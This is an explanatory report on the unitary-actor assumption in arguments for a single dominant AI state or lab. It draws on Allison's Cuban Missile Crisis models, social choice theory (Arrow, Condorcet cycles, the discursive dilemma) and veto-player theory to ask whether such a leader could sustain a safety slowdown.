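# Does a single AI leader act as one? The unitary-actor assumption in arguments for one dominant state or lab

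## What does it mean to treat a state or a lab as one actor?

To make the unitary-actor assumption is to treat a state or an organisation as a single decision-maker with one consistent set of goals and beliefs. People do this whenever they write that Russia wants a port or that a firm fears its competitors, and much of international relations theory rests on it. The assumption also appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people argue that the transition to very powerful AI would be safer if one state, company or joint project were far ahead, because that leader could slow down without a rival overtaking it.

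In a typical version of the argument, the leader has a six-month lead and spends three months of it on safety. A lead here means how long the leader could pause before its nearest rival caught up. This treats the lead like a household budget, with a single owner who decides to spend half of it.

In a real AI lab (a company that builds the most capable models), it is not obvious who decides whether to use a six-month lead to slow down. The chief executive might announce the slowdown, but the board may have to approve it, investors may have put in money because they expected a launch by a certain date, and a government may have a contract for the next model. Other people then have to carry out the decision. The managers who allocate computing power have to move it from training the next model to testing the present one. Research teams have to stop work that they think is going well, and not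 quietly continue it under another name. If the sales staff hear weeks into the slowdown that a rival is about to launch, somebody has to keep believing that the lead really is six months. If the leader is a state, the decision may also involve ministries, armed services, a legislature and private contractors.

The classic analysis of treating a state as one actor is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), by the political scientist Graham Allison. In the model he describes, the nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived options, and one estimate of what would follow from each option. He adds that such a decision-maker is "centrally controlled". In this report, treating a state or lab as one actor means assuming that its members share goals, share beliefs, and carry out orders. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and Allison's paper includes a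 case of each failing.

Parts of a state can have different goals. John F. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the US Air Force about 4 per cent more money, but the Air Force protested because its share of the total had gone down. A single actor who cared only about national security would have had no reason to object to the smaller share.

People within a state or lab can hold different beliefs even when they have no quarrel. On 12 September 1962 an agent of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in Cuba saw the rear end of a strategic missile. On 19 September the heads of US intelligence met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles on the island. The agent's report reached headquarters two days later. Nobody had hidden anything, and nine days was a normal time for such a report to arrive.

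After a warning of war in late November 1941, General Douglas MacArthur ordered his forces in the Philippines to move their heavy bombers to a safer airfield. His forces had still not moved them when the Japanese attacked. The army had spent the time reinforcing the island, which was what it knew how to do.

### Why theorists make the assumption anyway

Realism, the school of thought that sees states as the main actors in a world with no authority above them, openly assumes that each state acts as one. LibreTexts' open textbook *The Basics of Realism* says that national interests lead the state to speak and act "with one voice", especially in war. Kenneth Waltz gave realism its most influential modern form. Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, reports that Waltz started from two simple assumptions: states are the key actors and nothing sits above them, and their primary motive is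 to survive. From these, and from treating each state as one actor, Waltz derived a general theory of how states balance against each other's power. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* compare his method to that of Thomas Hobbes, who also drew large conclusions from few premises. The method only works if the theorist can ignore what goes on inside each state, because a theorist who first had to study relations between the army and the treasury in every country would never reach a general conclusion.

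The economist Thomas Schelling used the same device for nuclear deterrence. Suppose two nuclear powers have equal forces, but either could destroy the other's weapons by striking first. A rational government would then strike first to achieve some goals. Now suppose each would keep enough weapons after an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. No rational government would then strike, because it would be choosing its own destruction. So the ability to strike back prevents war, and equal forces alone do not. In a passage Allison quotes, Schelling acknowledges that strategic theory assumes an opponent who calculates from an "internally consistent" set of values.

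None of these writers thinks a state is literally a person. Allison himself calls the assumption a "productive shorthand", and Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, say its main purpose is to let scholars concentrate on the relations between states. A bolder defence holds that a model may leave out anything as long as its predictions are accurate.

That defence is fair, but it means the assumption's usefulness depends on the question. Internal quarrels may hardly matter to whether a government will start a war that would destroy it, because almost every faction (a group inside the state or lab with its own goals and some power to advance them) wants to survive. But they may decide whether a leader will hold back for three months when some of its factions would gain from pressing ahead, in which case a model without them omits the cause.

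Mearsheimer doubts that Waltz's theory predicts well even in international politics, the subject it was built to explain. He concludes that it is a better guide to how the world should work than to how it has worked. His objection is about rationality, not unity, because he reads Waltz as allowing that states often behave foolishly. A state or a lab can behave foolishly and still act as a single actor.

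### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained the blockade three times, using a different model of government each time. He picked this case because a small group of men made the decision under threat of nuclear war, and the single-actor model should have worked best under those conditions.

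In the rational actor model, the analyst asks what goal the nation had and shows how the action served it. Kennedy's advisers (the Executive Committee, or ExCom) considered six courses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. On this account, the United States chose the blockade because it was firm without being an attack, it left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and nobody could beat the US Navy in the Caribbean. Disagreement plays no part in the explanation because the model treats the nation as a single chooser.

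In the organisational process model, large organisations follow routines they worked out beforehand, and leaders mostly choose among the options those routines can deliver. During the Cuban missile crisis, most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a surgical strike. But the Air Force already had plans for dealing with Castro, and the plan it drew up involved as many as 500 sorties, against airfields and storage depots as well as missiles. It had also classed the missiles as "mobile", so its commander would promise no more than 90 per cent effectiveness for a smaller strike. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days. The surgical strike became a real option only then, when the blockade was already in place.

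Allison gives a starker example from 1914. The Russian Tsar could order only full mobilisation or none, because his army had no routine for partial mobilisation. A lab's leaders may likewise be unable to order a slowdown if their staff have never practised one.

Allison's bureaucratic politics model describes bargaining among top officials, each of whom sees a different problem from his own position. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought that the missiles made little strategic difference and that the danger was nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the missiles as a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, feared that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor, with the United States in the role of Japan. In Allison's account, the blockade won largely because McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen, the advisers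 the president trusted most, all came to back it. The president trusted the air strike's supporters less, and this hurt its chances more than their arguments helped.

### The critics, and what they left standing

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Stephen Krasner (1972) objected that this account lets presidents off far too lightly. He argued that a president is not just one bargainer among several, because he appoints the others, decides which of them to listen to, influences their budgets and can dismiss them. The members of the ExCom also did not simply speak for their departments. The Secretary of Defense was one of the doves, and Dean Acheson, who pressed hard for the air strike, had no department to defend. When an American plane was shot down over Cuba on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base, and Kennedy overruled it. Even the Air Force's bad estimate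 may not have mattered much, since Kennedy had other reasons to begin with a blockade and had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs landing to distrust military promises.

Krasner argued that bureaucracies make policy where the president is not paying attention, and that the president chooses where to pay attention. Krasner also disliked an implication of Allison's view, which is that voters have nobody to hold responsible if the bureaucracy decides.

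Bendor and Hammond criticized the logic of the models and said little about the history. They argue that Allison made the rational actor model too simple to succeed. His single actor faces no uncertainty, chooses once, and gives little thought to how the opponent will reply. A better-modeled single actor can behave in surprising ways. In one of their examples, the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or not. If the Americans look closely, the Soviets prefer not to install. If there are no missiles, the Americans prefer to save effort and look casually. But if they look casually, the Soviets prefer to install, and then the Americans prefer to look closely. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable.

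The odds follow from the payoffs. Bendor and Hammond give the United States 1 for a close inspection when there are missiles and −1 for a casual one, and −1 for a close inspection when there are none and 2 for a casual one. Let *p* be the probability that the Soviets install. The Americans have no reason to favour either kind of inspection when close inspection (on the left) and casual inspection (on the right) are worth the same to them:

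*p* − (1 − *p*) = −*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 3/5, so a perfectly unified Soviet government would install missiles three times in five, with no pattern that an outsider could find. Erratic behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that a government or a lab is divided, and finding out requires looking at how it works internally.

They also doubted that having many parts makes an organisation clumsy. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work independently on the same key component of its Polaris missile. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For three teams with even odds, that chance is seven in eight.

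Their most relevant objection is that Allison's bureaucratic politics model does not properly separate conflict over goals from conflict over beliefs. The members of the ExCom may all have wanted to get the missiles out without a war, but disagreed about whether an air strike would start one. People who differ only in their beliefs can try to persuade each other, while people who want different things may have to bargain. Two factions in a lab that argue about a slowdown could be having either kind of dispute, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book-length version of the theory in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found some of its conceptual problems still unresolved.

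The part of Allison's argument that survives is stronger on how decisions are carried out than on how they are made, as Krasner concedes. Kennedy told the Navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from the place and time of the first boarding that the ships had not moved, but he admits that his account is somewhat speculative, so it should not be given much weight. Krasner also notes that the Navy used the blockade to practise hunting submarines. It was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know there had been any contact, even though Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time.

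The submarine episode is an instance of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty a person (the principal) has in getting someone who acts for them (the agent) to do what they want when the agent knows more or wants something different. Bendor and Hammond point out that a president has to learn that there is a problem, decide what to do about it, and see that it gets done, and that his subordinates may know more than he does at each point. He can use several sources of information and pay close attention, which helps but doesn't always work. On 21 October Kennedy called in the Air Force's experts to ask again whether a surgical strike was possible, and on Allison's account he again got the wrong answer. A chief executive who asks whether a new model is safe to release depends in much the same way on the people who tested it.

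### Weak and strong unity

Unity comes in degrees. A leader has strong unity if it behaves like one person, with every part sharing the same goals and beliefs and carrying out orders. It has weak unity if it can keep to one important decision, whatever else its members disagree about. Kennedy's government never had strong unity, but it had weak unity on the main decision. Once he had settled on the blockade, the United States blockaded Cuba and did not bomb it, even though some in his government had supported an air strike.

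In the case of the six-month lead, weak unity would mean that the leader starts its three-month slowdown and completes it, even if the safety staff and the sales staff want different things. This is a much weaker requirement than strong unity, but it is still hard to meet. Kennedy held his government to one decision for a matter of days and had time for little else. A three-month slowdown would have to continue after the person who ordered it had turned to other business. If Krasner is right about attention, that is when the parts of an organisation begin to make their own policy.

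## Where do arguments for a single AI leader need this assumption?

People expect several benefits, including a slowdown, from a single AI leader that no rival can soon catch. They argue that the leader would have no rival to race, could use part of its lead to work on safety, could hold all the most advanced work to one safety standard, and could keep that work inside one security perimeter, which would give spies fewer places to steal from. Writers differ in which of these four claims they emphasize, and some of the claims depend on much more unity within the leader than others do.

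### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A world democracy could be a singleton, and so could a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of self-enforcing global norms. Each would qualify because it could solve all the major global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would do better by acting together but nobody can safely go first.

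Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One reason he gives for wanting a good one is that some coordination problems may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top.

A singleton needs less unity than its name suggests. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity would have to behave only "roughly like a coherent agent", and according to LessWrong's entry, a singleton can contain many forms of organisation, within strict limits. A world democracy whose parties fought bitterly over taxes would still qualify if it could reliably stop anyone from starting an AI race.

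But Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to keep its own parts coordinated on the major problems. A company could be five years ahead of everyone else and still be unable to stop two of its divisions from racing each other. Its lead would make it a single AI leader, but anyone calling it a singleton would still have to show that it could control its divisions.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a leader might become something like a singleton. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all economically useful work) would choose the rules its systems follow, and by default its governing board would have the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the project might automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military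 power. The project could then choose whether to give power back. The note does not assume who would control the project. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI existed. This is part of why the note prefers a project that several democratic governments control.

### Who would spend the lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the leader to be the US government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence". He argues that private labs are too easy to steal from and that competition pushes them to neglect safety. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a third-party digest,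 reports that he thinks American safety work would then mostly not matter. He also wants a healthy lead. The reading notes *AGI as National Security* put this at years rather than months, which would leave a margin for safety and stability.

According to the same notes, he imagines the labs merging "voluntarily" into a national effort rather than being literally nationalised. They would work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do, and Congress would fund the effort. A president, a legislature and several contractors would therefore share the lead, and a slowdown would need all of them to cooperate or at least not obstruct it.

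Aschenbrenner also relies on the government being divided. He writes that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). He therefore needs a government that is united enough to hold back for months but divided enough that nobody inside it can seize control. A constitution might allow both, for instance by letting one office order a pause while the courts and Congress guard against a coup. But the same checks might let Congress or a contractor block the pause.

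In a series of posts in 2022, Holden Karnofsky imagined the leader as a company called Magma that was close to building transformative AI, in a world much like that of 2022, and asked what it should do. Magma has to weigh the risk of deploying a dangerous system against the risk that somebody less careful will deploy one while it waits. This is a good way to work out what a careful lab should want. But in an actual lab, the head of safety may worry about the first risk while the head of sales worries about the second, and the lab may have no settled way to weigh them.

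The philosopher William MacAskill says much more about who would decide. In *An international project to develop AGI*, he proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic countries should have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. This would give them "breathing space", and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would like this extra time once AI systems can do research themselves, because far more labour would then be available for safety.

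MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds.

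Deploying a model is on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could approve it only with nearly all of the other founders' votes or some from later members. Pausing a training run is not on the list, so presumably a simple majority would decide it, and the United States has one by itself. The other members could block the public release of a finished model, but they could not order a slowdown in training against American wishes unless the project's agreed safety policy already required it. MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, though he doubts that the United States would accept this.

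MacAskill's voting rules show how a veto point, a person or body whose agreement is needed before a decision can change, can work for or against safety. A veto protects whatever is already happening, so it keeps an undeployed model from being released but also keeps a current training run going. Under these rules, whether the coalition can spend its lead depends largely on whether the US government can decide to do so and stick to that decision.

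MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research speeds up less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives are enough to make AI systems do what people want.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told his employees about three ways the AI race might end. The original report, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, presents them as proposals the industry has discussed. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026), he seemed to favour an international inspection body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit the most powerful systems before release and track the world's computing power.

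In the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading labs merge into one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single developer builds a system that can improve itself. It gains so much economic power that it can cut its rivals off from GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Altman called this outcome terrible and said he included it for completeness. Infobae notes that he had said in July that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if it brought some safety in the short term.

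So Altman does not defend one dominant lab. The merger comes closest to the case for a single leader, because it would remove the competition that tempts labs to release powerful systems without enough controls. That would work only if the labs stopped competing once they belonged to the same organisation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already setting up a much smaller joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Inc. Russia reports that they have not agreed on key questions about it. A merger would bring the people who disagree into one organisation without settling their disagreements.

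The endgame that Altman called terrible needs less unity than the merger does. A few executives could cut off a rival's chips with a handful of orders, while a merged lab would have to get former competitors to follow the same rules for years.

### What each claim asks of the leader

The four claims need shared goals, shared beliefs and obedience to orders in different amounts.

| Claim | Shared goals | Shared beliefs | Carrying out orders |
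|---|---|---|---|
| No rival to race | Teams must gain little from beating each other | Teams must not suspect each other of racing | Firm orders can make up for rival goals |
| A lead that can be spent | The strongest factions must accept a delay | Leaders must judge the length of the lead roughly right | Everyone who trains models must obey for months |
| One safety standard | Hardly needed if teams obey | Testers and managers must read the results alike | Every team must comply |
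| One security perimeter | Nobody with access may want to leak | Hardly needed | Every person with access must comply all the time |

The security perimeter involves the most people. Suppose 1,000 people can reach the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of no leak is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not even though almost everyone is loyal. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a secret state effort. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even this project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

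A single safety standard requires less unity, since a team can dislike a rule and still follow it. But it gives the leader only one chance to get the standard right. Three labs with three sets of tests, like the Navy's independent teams on the Polaris missile, may catch a fault that one lab misses, provided they can examine each other's models.

### Hadshar and Davidson's case against centralising

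Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine most of these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought updated in 2025. They ask what would change if the West had one project instead of several.

They expect less racing between Western developers, "but maybe not a lot less", because teams inside one project could still race each other. Having several projects may also be better than it seems, since a government could regulate them and competition sometimes helps safety. Rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

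The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up American development and lengthen the lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might centralise in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. It might also be less likely to pause when it mattered, even with a longer lead. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to explain why it should stop.

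Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than several small projects combined.

They worry most about concentrated power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Its designers could give it internal checks and require it to share access, but it could later drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

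Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation of several would fail, or if China speeds up less than they expect. They could also be wrong if somebody designs a single project that reliably shares access and resists a coup, or if AI is more likely to escape human control than they think (they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent). They believe that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

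They describe their research note as rough, and they reason from plausible incentives without estimating how large any of the effects are. They make the remark about teams in a single sentence and give no evidence for it. The first of the four claims depends on how much racing would continue inside one project, which therefore remains an open question.

### When one part of the state wins

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be self-defeating. It might provoke a war, and the winner of the race might lose control of the system it had built.

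Their third danger arises even if the winner keeps control of the system. A system that could overpower every other military would also give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That could be one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment. A coup would be far easier, and liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A race makes this worse because the builders have to work fast and in secret, without public input.

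Katzke and Futerman's argument begins by treating the United States as a single actor and ends with one part of it able to dominate the rest. This is fair as a criticism, because they take the single actor from their opponents, but their own hope that states will hold back also depends on it. In their model, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so a state should race only if it expects the other to. These payoffs are for the state as a whole, and an agency or company that expected to control the finished system might do better from a race that was bad for its country. If it had enough influence, the state might race even though it trusted its rival. The verification they recommend would show each government what the other was doing, but it wouldn't remove this faction's reason to race.

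### More unified than what?

Defenders of a single leader can reasonably answer much of this by saying that the leader only has to be more unified than the group of rivals it replaces. The head of a single lab can at least try to dismiss its managers or reassign its computing power, but has no such authority over other labs.

Suppose three independent labs agree to pause, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. A single leader with a 60 per cent chance of completing the same pause would be more reliable than the group, although less reliable than any one of the three labs. So pointing out that real leaders have factions isn't enough to refute the argument for a single leader.

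But a single leader brings costs of its own, such as concentrated power and a stronger reaction from China, and the world would bear these whether or not the pause ever happened. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the single leader completes a pause, *p*₀ the chance that the rivals do, *G* the value of the pause and *C* the extra cost of having one leader. Looking only at the pause, a single leader is worth having if

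(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *G* > *C*

A slightly more unified leader justifies only a small loss. In the example, the gap is about nine percentage points, so the loss would have to be less than about 9 per cent of the value of the pause.

The result also depends on whether anyone coordinates the three labs. The 51 per cent figure assumes that nobody does. A regulator who could make them all pause together could raise that figure and might erase the single leader's advantage, which is why Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several well-regulated ones. The reply is also weaker for the security claim than for the others. If a single project gives as many people access to the weights as the separate labs did, it has as many people who might leak them, however well its managers get along.

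## When can a group with different goals decide as one?

Suppose a lab with a six-month lead has to choose between a pause, a slowdown and full speed. A committee of three decides, and its members head the safety, commercial and product staff. They rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Pause | Slow | Full speed |
| Commercial | Full speed | Pause | Slow |
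| Product | Slow | Full speed | Pause |

The commercial head prefers a full pause to half speed, perhaps because he thinks half speed would lose the market without earning any credit for caution, while a pause would at least please regulators.

The committee votes on two options at a time, and each vote is two to one. The safety and commercial heads choose pause over slow, the safety and product heads choose slow over full speed, and the commercial and product heads choose full speed over pause. The committee therefore has no consistent ranking, even though every member does. This problem is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785.

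Whoever sets the order of the votes can now choose the winner. If the committee votes first between pause and slow, then between the winner and full speed, full speed wins. If the chair saves pause or slow for last instead, that option wins. Even after the committee decides, two of its three members will always prefer some other option. If it chose a three-month pause, the commercial and product heads could vote to end it at any weekly meeting.

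### Arrow's theorem

A natural response is to look for a better procedure than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could reliably turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. He imposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their standard form. For the lab they would mean:

- The procedure works whatever rankings the members turn out to have (unrestricted domain).
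- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If every member prefers slow to full speed, so does the group (weak Pareto).
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's (nondictatorship).
- The group's ranking of pause against slow depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on where they put full speed (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

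Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs can produce cycles, which one of the conditions forbids. A points system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example that carries over easily to a lab. Six of ten managers rank slow over full speed over pause, and the other four rank full speed over pause over slow. Full speed gets 14 points, slow gets 12 and pause gets 4, so full speed wins even though six managers prefer slow. Without pause on the list, slow wins by six to four. A manager who wants full speed therefore has a reason to keep pause on the list, although it is nobody's first choice.

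Arrow's conditions can be relaxed by requiring the group's strict preferences to be consistent but not its ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions hold, a set of members then holds the power. The group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in that set does, and it never goes against the strict preference of any one of them. The lab would avoid a dictator, but several people would each have a veto.

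The theorem rules out only procedures that work for every possible combination of rankings, and a particular lab may never meet a combination that causes trouble. Arrow also limited procedures to rankings, because he thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense. The theorem doesn't apply if a lab asks its managers to score the options instead, although managers who care about the result will be tempted to exaggerate.

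### How often do majorities cycle?

Cycles seem to be rare, at least in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys to reconstruct voters' preferences in 253 elections in 59 countries. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

Results from ranked ballots in real elections are similar. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a majority winner, meaning an option that beats every other one head to head, in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones. One exception was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

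Smaller groups have a majority winner less often. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, most of them far smaller than a public election, and about 26 per cent had no majority winner, though some of those were probably ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a clear majority winner in 86 per cent of a varied collection of rankings, but in only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities.

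Having more options can also make a majority winner less likely. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects figures showing that three voters who rank three options at random have no majority winner 5.6 per cent of the time. With eight options, this rises to 27 per cent. The paper also lists cycles that scholars have reported in the American, Swedish and Norwegian legislatures, including one over amendments to a 1953 farm spending bill. These cases are less certain than the ballot data because scholars usually have to reconstruct what the legislators preferred.

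Cycles are rare in elections because voters do not rank parties at random. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rate a party lower the further it is from them on the left-right scale, and seldom put the party in the middle last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 why this pattern helps prevent cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite point on the same scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

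In the lab, the options are ordered by speed, and only the commercial head breaks the pattern, because he ranks the middle option, slow, last. If he preferred slow to pause, slow would beat each of the other options by two votes to one. A committee that only has to choose a speed will therefore usually have a majority winner.

Real decisions also cover who gets the computing power, which customers get access and what to tell the government. With several issues at once, theory guarantees a majority winner only if preferences balance around a central point, which Barbaro and Kurella call highly unlikely. Yet they found almost no cycles, even though voters' ratings usually reflected two or three separate dimensions. But voters choose among a few fixed parties, while managers can keep proposing new packages until one splits the majority. This is probably the most likely way for cycles to arise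 in a lab, but none of these studies covers company boards. On the evidence so far, cycles threaten a leader's unity less than theory alone would suggest.

### The discursive dilemma

A group can also contradict itself when all its members want the same thing. Suppose three directors agree that the lab should release a model only if it passed its tests and the tests would catch the danger. They vote as follows:

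| Director | The model passed its tests | The tests would catch the danger | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director has reasoned correctly, but the board has accepted both conditions for release and voted against release. The philosophers List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It illustrates a general result they had proved two years earlier. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it must accept any consistent set of votes from each member, treat all members alike, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

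A board may not notice the problem if the questions come up months apart. It might approve the tests in January, accept in March that the model passed them, and refuse in April to release the model. The staff would think the board had changed its mind, although no director had. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* points out that panels of outside experts can have the same problem, so a lab cannot avoid it just by sending the decision to independent specialists.

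List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent, with consistent views that it acts on, but only if it gives up deciding every question by a separate majority vote.

The board could vote on each of the two conditions and release the model if both pass. It would then release the model against the wishes of two of the three directors. More conditions can make the result worse. Suppose release also requires that the weights are secure, and each director doubts a different condition. Each condition passes by two to one, and the board releases a model that every director thinks it should keep back.

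The board could instead vote only on release. It would then withhold the model without an agreed reason. Engineers who asked what to fix would learn that most directors were happy with the model's results and that most were happy with the tests.

If the board accepted only what all three directors believed, it would never contradict itself, but here it would have no view on any of the three questions. It could instead let the head of testing decide whether the model passed and let another expert judge the tests. That would give up equal treatment, and the directors would have to stand by judgments that most of them might reject.

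Some boards can keep ordinary majority voting. List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can stand in a line such that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If director C had also doubted the tests, the three could line up from the most confident to the least. The majority would then say that the model had passed, that the tests were inadequate and that the lab should not release it, which is what director B thinks. But a careful lab would probably want directors with different expertise, who are likely to doubt different things.

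### Vetoes and the default

Decisions in a lab or a government often require several people or bodies to all agree, rather than a majority vote. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this case, starting from the fact that every new policy replaces an existing one, the status quo. His 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* calls whoever holds a veto point a veto player.

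Suppose the lab's speed runs from 0, a complete pause, to 10. The safety head wants 1, the product head wants 5 and the commercial head wants 9. Each prefers whatever speed is closest to his or her own ideal, and all three must agree to any change. If the present speed is *s*, they will agree to a new speed *x* only if

|*x* − *i*| < |*s* − *i*| for each ideal speed *i* = 1, 5 and 9

If the present speed is 8, the safety and product heads would both accept any speed between 2 and 8, but the commercial head would accept only a speed between 8 and 10. No new speed satisfies everyone, so the lab stays at 8. It would likewise stay at any starting speed between 1 and 9. Even if the lab starts at 10, which is faster than anyone wants, the three can agree only on a speed above 8.

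The distance between the members' goals matters as well as the number of members. A fourth person with a veto who wanted a speed of 6 would make no difference, because 6 lies between the speeds preferred by people who can already block a change. But if the commercial head wanted 6 instead of 9, the lab could move from 8 to any speed between 4 and 8. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* states the general rule that policy is more stable when there are many veto players and their preferences diverge. To predict which change the members will make, we also need to know the order in which they decide. If the safety head could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she would propose a speed just above 4, while the commercial head, given the same power, would propose 6.

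Suppose the lab has already slowed to 2. The commercial and product heads want to speed up, but the safety head can stop them. The people and their vetoes haven't changed, but the vetoes now protect the slowdown. As with MacAskill's voting rules for an international project, the effect of requiring any number of sign-offs for a risky step depends on what happens when there is no agreement.

The default is not always obvious. A lab's rules may require approval for each new training run, but if the lab has already paid for the chips and promised customers a launch date, people will treat the launch as the default and expect anyone who wants a delay to justify it.

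### What could make a real leader decide as one?

A dictator would remove the cycle, and a chief executive with the final say comes close to being one. But results can mislead outsiders about who has such power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conformist on a committee of three who always copies his neighbor. He is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows. A chief executive who always backs what most of the managers want would look just as powerful. Even a real dictator has to rely on other people for information and to carry out orders, as Kennedy did during the missile crisis.

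The committee can more easily agree on an agenda, fixing the order of its votes and promising not to reopen the result for three months. But when majorities cycle, choosing the order means choosing the winner, so the factions may fight over the agenda instead. The committee also needs a way to stop a majority from breaking its promise.

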